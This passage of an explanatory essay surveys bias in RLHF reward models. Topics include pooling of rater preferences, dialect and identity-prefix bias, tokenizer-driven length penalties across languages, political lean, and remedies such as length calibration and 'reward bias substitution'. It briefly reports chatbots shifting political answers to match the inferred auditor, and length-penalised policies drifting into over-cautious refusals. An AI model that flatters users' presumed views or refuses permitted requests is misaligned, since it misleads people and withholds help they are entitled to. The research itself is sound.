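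Ghafouri and colleagues apply the theory to human raters and argue that developers should check whether ratings measure preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. One person in their data rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harm of two versions of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0. The researchers suggest discarding or giving less weight to responses that reflect no opinion, and training on those that pass tests such as staying the same over time and under rewording.

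Ghafouri and colleagues' tests can show that a rating is a valid measure of what the rater prefers, so a sincere prejudice would pass them. Jacobs and Wallach's question is whether the rating is a valid measure of how good the answer is. Ghafouri and colleagues note a related gap in their tests, which is that raters can each be perfectly consistent while understanding "helpful" differently. One may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical.

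The measurement framework unifies the faults better than the appeal to a justified reward does, because it lists different ways to fail and includes ways to look for each. Still, Jacobs and Wallach bring the moral question back in two places. The first is consequential validity, which requires asking what kind of world we want. A traditional engineer might object that this has nothing to do with measurement, since a ruler isn't inaccurate just because someone used it to build a kitchen counter that a wheelchair user can't reach. Jacobs and Wallach reply that measurements change how people understand the thing measured, which is plausible for a chatbot that teaches millions of people what a good answer looks like.

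They also separate disputes about how to measure an agreed idea from disputes about which idea to measure, and say that the second kind are disputes about values. An argument about length is usually about measurement, since most people agree that padding doesn't belong in a good answer, but an argument about the nurse may be about values, because people can disagree about whether a good answer has to avoid reinforcing stereotypes.

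### Whose preference does the score record?

Thirty of the 100 raters disliked the stereotype, and the reward model turned all 100 opinions into one score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what this kind of pooling does. They call anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model can't see "hidden context", and the rater's identity is an example. They proved that if developers compare every pair of answers equally often, and the reward model is flexible enough, it will rank the answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others:

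$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$.

With two answers, the Borda count follows the majority, but with more it may not. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green and green above blue, while three rank blue above red and red above green. Red wins seven of the individual comparisons, blue six and green two, so red gets the highest score although three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would have won three to two. The three could also make blue win by claiming to prefer green to red, which would give blue six wins, green five and red four. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

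Red isn't obviously the wrong result, since it is nobody's last choice. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) explains that when there is no true answer to recover, theorists judge a voting rule by the principles it satisfies. One principle is that the favourite of a majority should win, and the Borda count violates it. How developers assign pairs to raters can also matter. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF does respect majorities if only one rater judges each pair.

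*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) showed that a reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features can score B above A even when every rater prefers A. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that this can still happen with more complex reward models, including simple neural networks of any fixed width. The training loss gives most influence to comparisons that are common or between very different answers, so the model may get a rare comparison wrong even when all raters agree on it. For weighted sums, they could rule this out under idealised conditions, where comparisons are spread evenly over all the ways answers can differ. Unlike the 70–30 case, such a ranking is plainly a statistical error, because it contradicts every rater.

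### When a minority cares more

Pooling raters' comparisons also ignores how strongly each rater prefers one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, whose customers mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of students lose one unit of usefulness by reading about the grant and the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant would raise usefulness by 3.2 units on average, but 80% of the comparisons would favor omitting it, so the reward model would learn to score answers higher when they leave it out.

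Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no amount of data can reliably fix this problem, because no algorithm can always rank answers correctly by average usefulness from choices alone. Pooling gives the right ranking if raters vary by a similar amount on every answer, but the grant divides people much more than most advice does. The researchers add that counting how strongly people feel can favour whoever has the most extreme preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes pooling as training for a "mythical" representative user, and analyses how much worse off real users are than they would be under the policy with the highest average usefulness.

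Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model learn a range of scores for each answer. A developer who sees a wide range can tell that something unseen, perhaps a division among raters, is affecting the choices. This method would reveal the 70–30 split but not a prejudice that all 100 raters shared.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) focus on the people who lose out. They trained single reward models on comparisons from two GPT-4-simulated groups with different tastes and varied the size of the groups.

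| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10 to 1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than chance. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The policy learned to write positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, although the majority hardly cared about length. Excess length usually wrongs nobody, but here it was a fairness problem because it went against the minority's wishes.

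Their method sorts raters into groups by their choices, trains a reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$, and then trains one policy to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_u\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

In one test judged by GPT-4, the minority preferred this policy's answers to those of the original language model 60% of the time, compared with 45% for a policy trained on comparisons pooled at a ratio of 10 to 1. The majority's preference rate was also slightly higher, at 57.5% compared with 55%.

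Later work has questioned the rule. *MPO* (2025) says it has notable practical limitations. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that adding a constant to all of one group's scores fits that group's choices equally well, but can change which group appears worst off, and so which policy wins. A weighted sum is the only way of combining the groups' rewards that avoids this. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes giving each group influence in proportion to its size.

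These rules lead to very different policies. The table shows roughly how often each policy would give the stereotyped answer, starting from an even split. These figures apply when the raters form two groups with equally strong but opposite preferences, and both groups' scores are centred on zero.

| Rule | 70 of 100 raters prefer the stereotype | 5 of 100 prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling, $\beta=1$ | 70% | 5% |
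| Pooling, $\beta=0.1$ | Almost always | Almost never |
| Serving the worst-off group | 50% | 50% |
| In proportion to group size | 70% | 5% |

Each rule has some claim to be fair to raters, so choosing between them is itself a question of fairness, and it can't be answered from the comparisons. In the Pell Grant case, being fairer to the outvoted raters would also help the users who need the advice. In the stereotype case, it can hurt the people the stereotype describes. If only five raters like the stereotype, serving the worst-off group raises the stereotype's frequency from 5% to 50%, and the people it describes may not be among the raters.

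## Which cases are both measurement errors and unfair treatment?

Some faults seem to be both measurement errors and unfair treatment, because the reward model incorrectly scores a feature, such as a grammatical construction, that is more common in one group's writing than in another's. A preference for padding is usually only an error, and a prejudice learned accurately from the training data can be unfair without being a statistical error.

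### African American Language

Many Black people in the United States and Canada speak African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. A speaker might ask "What my partner iPhone PIN?", without the verb "is". In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models score answers in AAL as accurately as answers in White Mainstream English, their term for what others call Standard American English.

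"Rejected Dialects" tested 17 reward models on 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. Software rewrote all three texts in African American Language (AAL). If the rewriting preserves the meaning, the better answer should still rank first. All 17 models ranked it first less often in AAL, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

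Some of the individual mistakes were serious. One model scored a refusal highest when the question about the partner's PIN was in standard English, but preferred the answer that gave the PIN as "1234" when the question was in AAL. Another model compared replies to someone who asked where to have a sick dog put down. It preferred a sympathetic reply that suggested seeing a vet when the replies were in standard English, but a flat refusal when they were in AAL.

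This accuracy gap is a measurement error, since the better answer should score higher in either variety. It is also plausibly unfair, because a policy trained on these scores would learn less about helping people who write in AAL. If the reward models became equally accurate in both varieties, this particular complaint would no longer apply.

Mire and colleagues also compared AAL and standard English replies to the same prompt. All 17 models scored the standard English reply higher, even when the prompt was in AAL. Training on such scores would push a chatbot to answer everyone in standard English.

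Part of this preference may come from reward models scoring unnatural text lower. AAL-speaking linguistics students had rated the output of one of the rewriting tools only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, though 4.69 for preserving meaning. On 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets, the preference was no longer consistent. Six models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAL higher and two showed no clear preference. But those texts had no prompts, which reward models are normally given, so this test isn't conclusive either.

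Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, also found no uniform penalty. The study gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in both varieties, each time with the same correct answer. Eight models scored the two versions differently, but the effects were small and their direction depended on the task. On average, the standard English version scored higher for problems about algorithms, and the AAL version scored higher for problems about planning. However, the dialect was in the prompt, and an equal shift in the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't affect the ideal policy, so these gaps are weak evidence of how a chatbot would treat AAL speakers. Mire and colleagues' results are more informative because they compare two replies to the same prompt.

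Whether steering AAL speakers towards standard English is an error depends on how a chatbot ought to reply to them. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A reward model that favours standard English replies might therefore match what many of these users want. Others may feel that the system treats their speech as not good enough. Better data could show how many people hold each view, but not whether the majority's preference should determine how the chatbot replies to everyone.

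Even a developer who wanted a chatbot to use dialect would find it hard to measure success. *DiaLLM* (2026), a study of 18 varieties of English, found that the training method that scored highest on a dialect reward did not produce the output evaluators found most convincing.

### Answers that begin "I am a woman"

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) studied a more direct mention of identity. They trained reward models on public preference data, including posts from Reddit forums, where readers' votes supplied the comparisons. They then put different statements of identity in front of two copies of the same answer. Since the copies were otherwise identical, an unbiased model should choose each about half the time.

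These are the results for a model trained on a legal advice forum:

| First copy begins with | Second copy begins with | Model prefers the first |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | No statement | 98.8% |
| "I am a man." | No statement | 93.0% |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 90.5% |
| "I am black." | "I am white." | 79.4% |

The statements could also outweigh the quality of the advice. This model normally agreed with the forum's voters 79% of the time, but its accuracy fell by 18 points when only the worse answer began with "I am a woman." A model trained on a human resources forum fell to 47% accuracy, worse than chance, when the better answer came from "a man" and the worse one from "a woman".

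The direction of the bias depended on the data. On HH-RLHF, where language models wrote the answers, the reward models gave higher scores to answers with no identity statement, and tended to score "white" above "black". The base models' preferences differed before this training but converged when they were trained on the same data, so Kumar and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the datasets. Perhaps voters on advice forums reward answers that open with a credential, such as "I am a lawyer", and the models extended this to other statements beginning "I am". That could explain why answers with any identity statement scored higher than answers without one, but not why "woman" scored higher than "man".

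The scores are wrong because legal advice doesn't improve when the adviser mentions her sex. Who would be wronged depends on how the scores are used. A chatbot trained on them might learn to claim to be a woman, which would mislead all its users alike. But if a forum used the reward model to rank its members' advice, a man could be ranked below a woman whose advice was no better, and members who didn't mention their identity would do worst.

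In that case, correcting the measurement would probably remove the whole complaint. Kumar and colleagues repeated each training comparison three times with randomly chosen identity statements and kept the original verdict. The retrained models showed almost no preference between "man" and "woman", and the statements affected their accuracy much less. The models also came to prefer answers with no statement, which seems reasonable when the statement is irrelevant.

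### Physicists and economists

Swapping a word can't reveal unfairness between groups that ask different questions, so Song, Yao and colleagues compared eight academic fields, which they treat as occupational groups, in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025). For each field, they gave eight reward models 2,000 requests to write an abstract for a paper with a given title, each paired with the paper's real abstract as the answer. They assumed that the experts' abstracts were equally good in every field, so a fair model should give each field the same average score.

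In each model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields had significantly different averages. The largest gap between two fields ranged across the models from about 10% to 263% of the model's overall average.

Those percentages are hard to compare because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. If two fields average 1 and 3, the gap is 100% of the overall average. Adding 10 to every score reduces that to 17%, although the fields still differ by 2 points. Song and colleagues suggest that better reward models are also fairer, because the two that rank highest on RewardBench have the smallest percentage gaps. But one of those two, Nemotron-4-340B, has the second-largest differences by a statistical test that doesn't depend on the zero point.

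A more basic problem is that each abstract answers a different prompt, so the gap matters only if a developer compares scores across prompts. The same is true of the "helpful" and "harmless" scores in HH-RLHF. To find out whether reward models serve economists worse, researchers could check how often each model gives the better of two economics abstracts the higher score, as Mire and colleagues did for dialects.

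### Languages that need more tokens

Length bias can become unequal when people write in different languages. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, cuts some languages into smaller pieces than others. According to *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026), Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens for the same content. Câmara also compared tokenizers on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The table shows token counts relative to English for two of the tokenizers.

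| Language | Pythia (2023) | o200k, a commercial tokenizer (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| Hindi | 5.55 | 1.53 |
| Tamil | 9.71 | 2.31 |
| Yoruba | 5.46 | 3.14 |
| Amharic | 10.02 | 6.76 |

The gaps have narrowed but not closed. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test in 43 languages, Claude used 2.71 times as many tokens to read questions in Thai as in English, and 2.01 times as many to answer them. The gaps also have causes other than neglect of smaller languages. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) found large differences even among tokenizers that were each trained on a single language, with the same method and amount of data.

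Suppose a developer discourages padding by deducting 0.001 from the reward for every token. An extra explanation would add 0.15 to the quality of an answer. It takes 100 tokens in English and 200 in a language that needs twice as many. The following figures are calculated, not experimental. The last row assumes, as in earlier examples, that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that the reference model includes the explanation half the time.

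| | English | Language needing twice the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Deduction for length | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Net change in reward | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Optimal policy includes the explanation | 62% of the time | 38% of the time |

The penalty is twice as large for the same content in the second language, so its speakers more often get an answer without the useful explanation. The penalty also rewards the policy for switching to English. An answer of 400 tokens in the user's language loses 0.2 more reward than the same answer in 200 tokens of English. If nothing else in the reward favoured the user's language, and the reference model used both languages equally often, the optimal policy would reply in English 88% of the time.

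A penalty can depend on output length even if its formula has no explicit length term. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) points out that a KL penalty summed over tokens equals the average penalty per token multiplied by the number of tokens, so it can favour shorter outputs.

Other penalties avoid the problem. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes one that compares the length $\ell$ of a correct answer with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the correct answers to the same prompt. If a language doubles every length, the factor cancels:

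$$\frac{2\ell-2\mu}{2s}=\frac{\ell-\mu}{s}$$

This works only if all the answers are in the same language. If some are in English, they will tend to be shorter than average, so they keep their advantage.

The conditions for unequal pressure occur in practice. *Magistral* (2025) describes training on problems in English and six other languages, with a penalty for answers close to a fixed maximum length. A bonus for staying in the same language would have countered any pressure to switch languages. But it seems no one has yet directly measured whether such penalties make answers worse in some languages than in others.

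The closest evidence comes from testing models after training. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Mind the Cap*, gave the model Qwen3-8B mathematics problems in Thai. With a limit of 256 tokens, it got only 6% right when it reasoned in Thai. Raising the limit to 652 tokens, to allow for the extra tokens Thai needs, increased its accuracy by 38.9 percentage points. Starting from a limit of 1,024 tokens, a similar increase made almost no difference. A model trained under a very tight limit would therefore often get no reward for Thai reasoning that was on its way to a correct answer.

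A drift towards English during training wouldn't prove that a length penalty was responsible. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that reinforcement learning pushed models to reason in the language that dominated their earlier training, especially when the problems were hard. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, used a reward with no length term. Models rewarded for reasoning in English still did 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points better on average than models rewarded for reasoning in the prompt's language, and the advantage was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. Reasoning in English can therefore improve results simply because the model is better at it.

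A developer could correct the penalty by dividing each token count by the language's usual token ratio to English. Deductions for the same content would then be about equal, which would remove the complaint about the reward. But where companies charge by the token, users would still pay more in languages that need more tokens. They may also get less accurate answers. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that accuracy in African languages tended to fall as the number of tokens per word rose, though a shortage of training data probably explains part of this.

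### Is a political lean an error?

People disagree about what an accurate score for a political view would be. In an early test, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They trained on each of four collections of facts with base models of three sizes, after removing the little political content they found. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, usually by more in larger models, although the pattern reversed for statements about taxes. Differences in style didn't seem to explain most of the gap, and the researchers left the cause open.

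More recent evidence comes from chatbots, so it doesn't show whether newer reward models lean the same way. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six chat models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six leaned left by default but moved to the right when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican. Part of the left lean may therefore come from tailoring answers to the kind of person who usually runs such tests.

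A reward model that is supposed to measure truth shouldn't score one opinion about the right level of tax higher than another, since neither is a factual claim. A difference in their scores is an error, and people whose opinions score lower have some reason to call it unfair. Statements about climate change are different because they often include factual claims. If the left-leaning statement in a pair is more accurate, a reward model that scored both equally would be politically even-handed but worse at measuring truth.

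Some people may not consider the lean a fault. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) takes the position in its title that models aligned with human values will lean left. Anyone who agrees could see the lean as a result of successful training, but a conservative user whose views a chatbot marks down is unlikely to accept that explanation. Better measurement could remove the unjustified gap in scores between opinions about tax, but it couldn't settle whether the score should track the facts, public opinion or an even balance between the parties.

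### Two questions about one bias

When a fault is both a measurement error and unfair, reducing the error doesn't always reduce the unfairness. In Mire and colleagues' test, OffsetBias-8B picked the better answer in 88% of comparisons in standard English and 83% of those in African American Language (AAL). The table shows hypothetical changes a developer could make.

| Change | Accuracy in standard English | Accuracy in AAL | Gap |
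|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 83% | 5 points |
| Improve AAL only | 88% | 88% | 0 |
| Worsen standard English only | 83% | 83% | 0 |
| Improve both equally | 93% | 88% | 5 points |

Making the reward model less accurate on standard English would remove the inequality, but it would add errors without helping speakers of African American Language (AAL). If accuracy improved equally for both groups, everyone would face fewer errors, but the gap between them would stay the same. A developer therefore has to check both how often the scores are wrong and whether anyone has a complaint about how the errors are distributed.

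Whether a bias is a measurement error and whether it treats people unfairly are separate questions, so we can't sort biases into measurement errors and unfair preferences. The answers can also change while the bias stays the same. A deduction of 0.001 per token treats all users alike if they all write in English, but it gives some of them worse responses than others if half of them write in Thai.

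## Which remedies does each description recommend, and do they work?

The simplest remedy for a length bias is to charge for every character. If $r(x)$ is the score of an answer and $|x|$ is its length, the corrected score is

$$r(x) - \alpha\,|x|$$

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu et al., 2025) tests this penalty with $\alpha = 0.001$. Assuming six characters per word, the penalty deducts 0.90 from the 150-word answer about the tides and 0.36 from the 60-word one. Their scores fall from 2.2 and 1.2 to 1.30 and 0.84, so the padded answer still wins, but by 0.46 instead of 1. Doubling the rate would put the short answer slightly ahead. The right rate differs between reward models because their scores use different units.

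A developer who uses this remedy treats the bias as a measurement error. The developer assumes that a score consists of quality plus something extra, and the remedy works if subtracting the extra part leaves a more accurate measure of quality.

### Finding the right deduction

Huang and colleagues' own method estimates the deduction from the reward model's scores. They assume that a score is the sum of a true reward $r^*$ and a bonus $b$ that depends only on length:

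$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(|x|)$$

The method estimates the length bonus by averaging the scores of answers of about the same length, then subtracts that average from each score. An answer gets credit only for scoring higher than others of its length. A refined version fits a line through the scores of answers of similar length, giving the most weight to those closest in length. The method needs no retraining, and correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

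Across 33 reward models, the refined version raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points, compared with 2.18 for the fixed penalty. Individual results ranged from a loss of about one point to a gain of more than nine, and the most biased models gained the most.

The method relies on the strong assumption that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. In the earlier dataset of long and short answers, the perfect reward model gave every good answer 1, and its scores averaged 0.7 for long answers and 0.3 for short ones. After the subtraction, a good long answer scores 0.3 and a good short one scores 0.7, so the correction has biased a perfect reward model against long answers.

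Other methods change the reward model itself. ODIN (2024) trains two scores together, one that tracks length and one that does not, and developers then discard the length score. Lamparth and colleagues report that it brought the correlation between length and the remaining score close to zero and improved policies at a given answer length. Two later groups rebuilt it and found no advantage over an ordinary reward model, though one of those attempts may have gone wrong.

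Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, object that a fixed penalty per token assumes the bonus for length grows linearly. They trained a small model to predict an answer's score from its length alone. The predicted score rose steadily up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or even fell slightly. Suppose the bonus is 0.01 per token for the first 100 tokens and nothing after that. A 300-token answer gains 1 point from its length, but a fixed penalty of 0.01 per token would deduct 3.

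Zhao and colleagues then trained the reward model to agree with human choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small model's predictions. The table gives their results for one base model. The win rate measures how often a policy trained with each reward model's outputs beats the same policy before that training, adjusted for the judge's bias toward longer responses.

| Reward model | Accuracy on all pairs | Where raters chose the longer answer | Where raters chose the shorter answer | Policy's win rate | Policy's average length in tokens |
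|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 244 |
| Fitted correction | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 62.2% | 174 |

The fitted correction produced the best policy but had the lowest overall accuracy. Zhao and colleagues explain that the raters chose the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs, so a reward model gains accuracy on those pairs overall by relying on length. The policy result supports this explanation.

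The researchers don't claim to know how much the raters overvalue length. They acknowledge that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so the right correlation between length and score may not be zero.

### Departing from the data

Developers can also train a reward model to ignore a stereotype. C2PO, a method Lamparth and colleagues reviewed, targets stereotypes and structural shortcuts together. This remedy makes sense if the reward model picked up the stereotype by accident. But if 70 of 100 raters sincerely prefer the stereotyped answer, there is no measurement error to correct, and removing the stereotype requires someone to decide to overrule them.

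Overruling them makes the reward model fit the data less well. A model that predicts the 70–30 split has an average log-loss of 0.61 on those comparisons, while one that scores the two answers equally has a loss of 0.69. Because the remedy worsens the usual measure of accuracy, its success has to be judged by something else, such as whether the policy writes fewer stereotypes.

Equal scores may not achieve even that. If the reference model already gives the stereotyped answer 90% of the time, a reward that is indifferent between the two answers leaves the figure at 90%. To bring it down to 50%, the developer would have to score the neutral answer higher by

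$$\beta \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.2\,\beta$$

which is 0.22 when $\beta = 0.1$. The two answers are equally good, so these scores are wrong as a measure of quality, but they produce the intended behaviour.

Other remedies for unfairness change the procedure rather than individual scores. A developer can require a reward model to be about equally accurate for different groups, recruit raters from groups that the original pool left out, or choose another rule for combining their votes. These methods help if the complaint is that some people's preferences counted for too little, but they don't help much against a prejudice that every group of raters shares.

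The people a stereotype describes may not be among the raters, which is a reason to give them a say in what the system should reward and a way to complain about what it writes. Complaints can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. For example, blind users will notice that padding is a particular nuisance to them, which a rater comparing two answers on a screen won't. However, it is hard to measure how well such a procedure works, because a fall in complaints may mean that the answers have improved or that people have given up complaining.

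### When to respond, and who should

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London advise deciding first whether a bias is a problem all things considered. They imagine a self-driving car that protects its passengers at the expense of people outside. Whether someone calls the car biased depends on whether they think all lives should count equally or passengers may come first. But if people will trust self-driving cars only when the cars favour passengers, and the cars would greatly reduce road deaths, there may be an obligation to keep the bias.

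Danks and London list several responses to a bias that does need one. Developers can restrict the system to settings where the bias does no damage, or build a new algorithm without it. They can also offset one bias with another, as in the example of the extra 0.22 points for the neutral answer. Sometimes whoever uses the output has to correct for the bias. A school that can't remove the length bias from its essay grader could have a teacher reread every short essay with a low mark.

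When no response fully works, someone has to choose the least bad bias, which often means deciding whether to violate a statistical standard or a moral or legal one. Danks and London think these choices require judging which values matter more and looking beyond the technology and even its immediate users.

They don't say who should make the final decision. Their argument suggests that neither engineers nor product managers have special authority over it, although engineers are well placed to decide how to remove a dependence on length. But somebody in the company will make the decision, and it is better if that person has to explain it to the people it affects.

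### Where the pressure goes

All these remedies change the reward, but training still pushes the policy to maximise it. Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one faulty feature can therefore shift the pressure onto another, an effect they call reward bias substitution. Faulty features are often correlated with one another and with quality. For example, a hedge such as "I'm not certain, but" adds words, so a length penalty also discourages admissions of doubt, which many reward models already penalise.

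Developers can easily miss the shift because of how they check their corrections. They typically estimate, from a fixed set of answers, how much a reward model relies on length, then subtract that amount and confirm on similar answers that the reliance is gone. But the policy learns to write different answers, in which length, confidence and quality may be related in other ways.

To classify the results, the researchers compare the policy trained on the original reward, $\pi$, with the policy trained on the corrected one, $\pi'$. They measure two changes:

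$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R], \qquad \Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j]$$

Here $R$ is the true reward, and $\phi_j$ is a faulty feature other than the one the developer meant to remove. The first change shows whether the policy's answers improved, and the second shows whether this other faulty feature also changed.

| Average true reward | No other faulty feature changes | Another faulty feature changes |
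|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Whether a correction works can also depend on which answers the developer used to estimate it. For instance, a length correction fitted to human choices may work where one fitted to an AI judge's choices fails.

### Why a fixed test set can't settle it

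Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the set includes the true reward of every answer.

Their proof uses three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds all three, the correction removes length, and the true reward is quality alone. The features are uncorrelated in the test set. The researchers keep all of this fixed and change only the language model that training starts from. Length may be correlated with confidence or quality in that model's writing, and removing the reward for length changes each of these two features by minus its correlation with length, divided by $\beta$. The table sets $\beta$ to 1.

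| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length improves quality in the first row, where the starting model's longer answers tend to be worse, and lowers it in the last row, where they tend to be better. The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in every row, so any score computed from them is also the same.

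"Substitution" is an odd word for the third row, where confidence falls, but the definition counts any change in another faulty feature, even a welcome one. The proof doesn't depend on confidence falling. If longer answers were less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 and the rest of the row would stay the same.

Fixed tests can still be useful despite the theorem. In a study cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Wen and colleagues trained policies with ten reward models and compared the results with the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench. The correlation was 0.75 when the reward model selected the best of several answers and 0.61 when it trained the policy. A test score is therefore a reasonable guide to which reward model to try, but not proof that a correction worked.

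A second theorem shows that developers can tell the outcomes apart if they measure the true reward and every other faulty feature in both policies' answers. In practice, the researchers recommend using the corrected reward for a short training run, or to select among a policy's answers, and repeating this with at least two starting models. Developers should report at least the changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. They should also report whether the correction changed the spread of the scores, since that affects training too.

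This evidence is hard to get because it requires knowing the true reward and having a complete list of faulty features. When the concern is overconfidence, accuracy on factual questions can stand in for the true reward. But people disagree about what the true reward is for the nurse's pronoun, so they can't use the theorem to check whether a correction succeeded until they settle that disagreement or at least choose a standard.

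### A length penalty that made answers worse

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the scores of a recent Skywork reward model. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens and trained four policies at each penalty. They tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For each TriviaQA answer, the policy also had to give the probability that the answer was right.

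| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
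| Correct answers that turn wrong after the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The largest penalty shortened answers from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the policy also got fewer open questions right while its stated confidence rose. Without the penalty, accuracy and stated confidence stayed close to their levels before training, so the penalty caused the change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have seen shorter answers and no loss of ability.

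Accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by only 4. This is harmful substitution by the researchers' definitions, since another faulty feature rose and the true reward fell. But it doesn't show that pressure towards confidence made the answers wrong. The heavy penalty may have damaged the policy's answers in some other way, with the small rise in confidence as a side effect. The steady MMLU score is evidence against general damage, but not against damage limited to open questions.

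Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly measure whether the trained policy's reward depended more on confidence. They also used only one reward model, one starting model and one set of training prompts. The four policies with the largest penalty varied a good deal, and the 95% interval for their TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

Sycophancy, the last row of the table, didn't change significantly, though the researchers had some reason to expect that it might. In a separate analysis of 14,375 replies to Reddit posts whose posters other users had judged to be at fault, replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A penalty on length could therefore favour telling people they were right. The penalty apparently didn't have this effect in the experiment, or the effect was too small to detect.

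Lamparth and colleagues cite similar shifts in other research. In work by Miao and colleagues, policies trained with a length penalty drifted into over-cautious refusals. In work on image classifiers, removing one misleading cue increased reliance on another.

### A correction that passed its own test

Lamparth and colleagues also retested Huang and colleagues' calibration on the five reward models from the padding experiment. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers and used the reward model to pick the best. Across all prompts together, the average correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the calibration appears to work by this measure.

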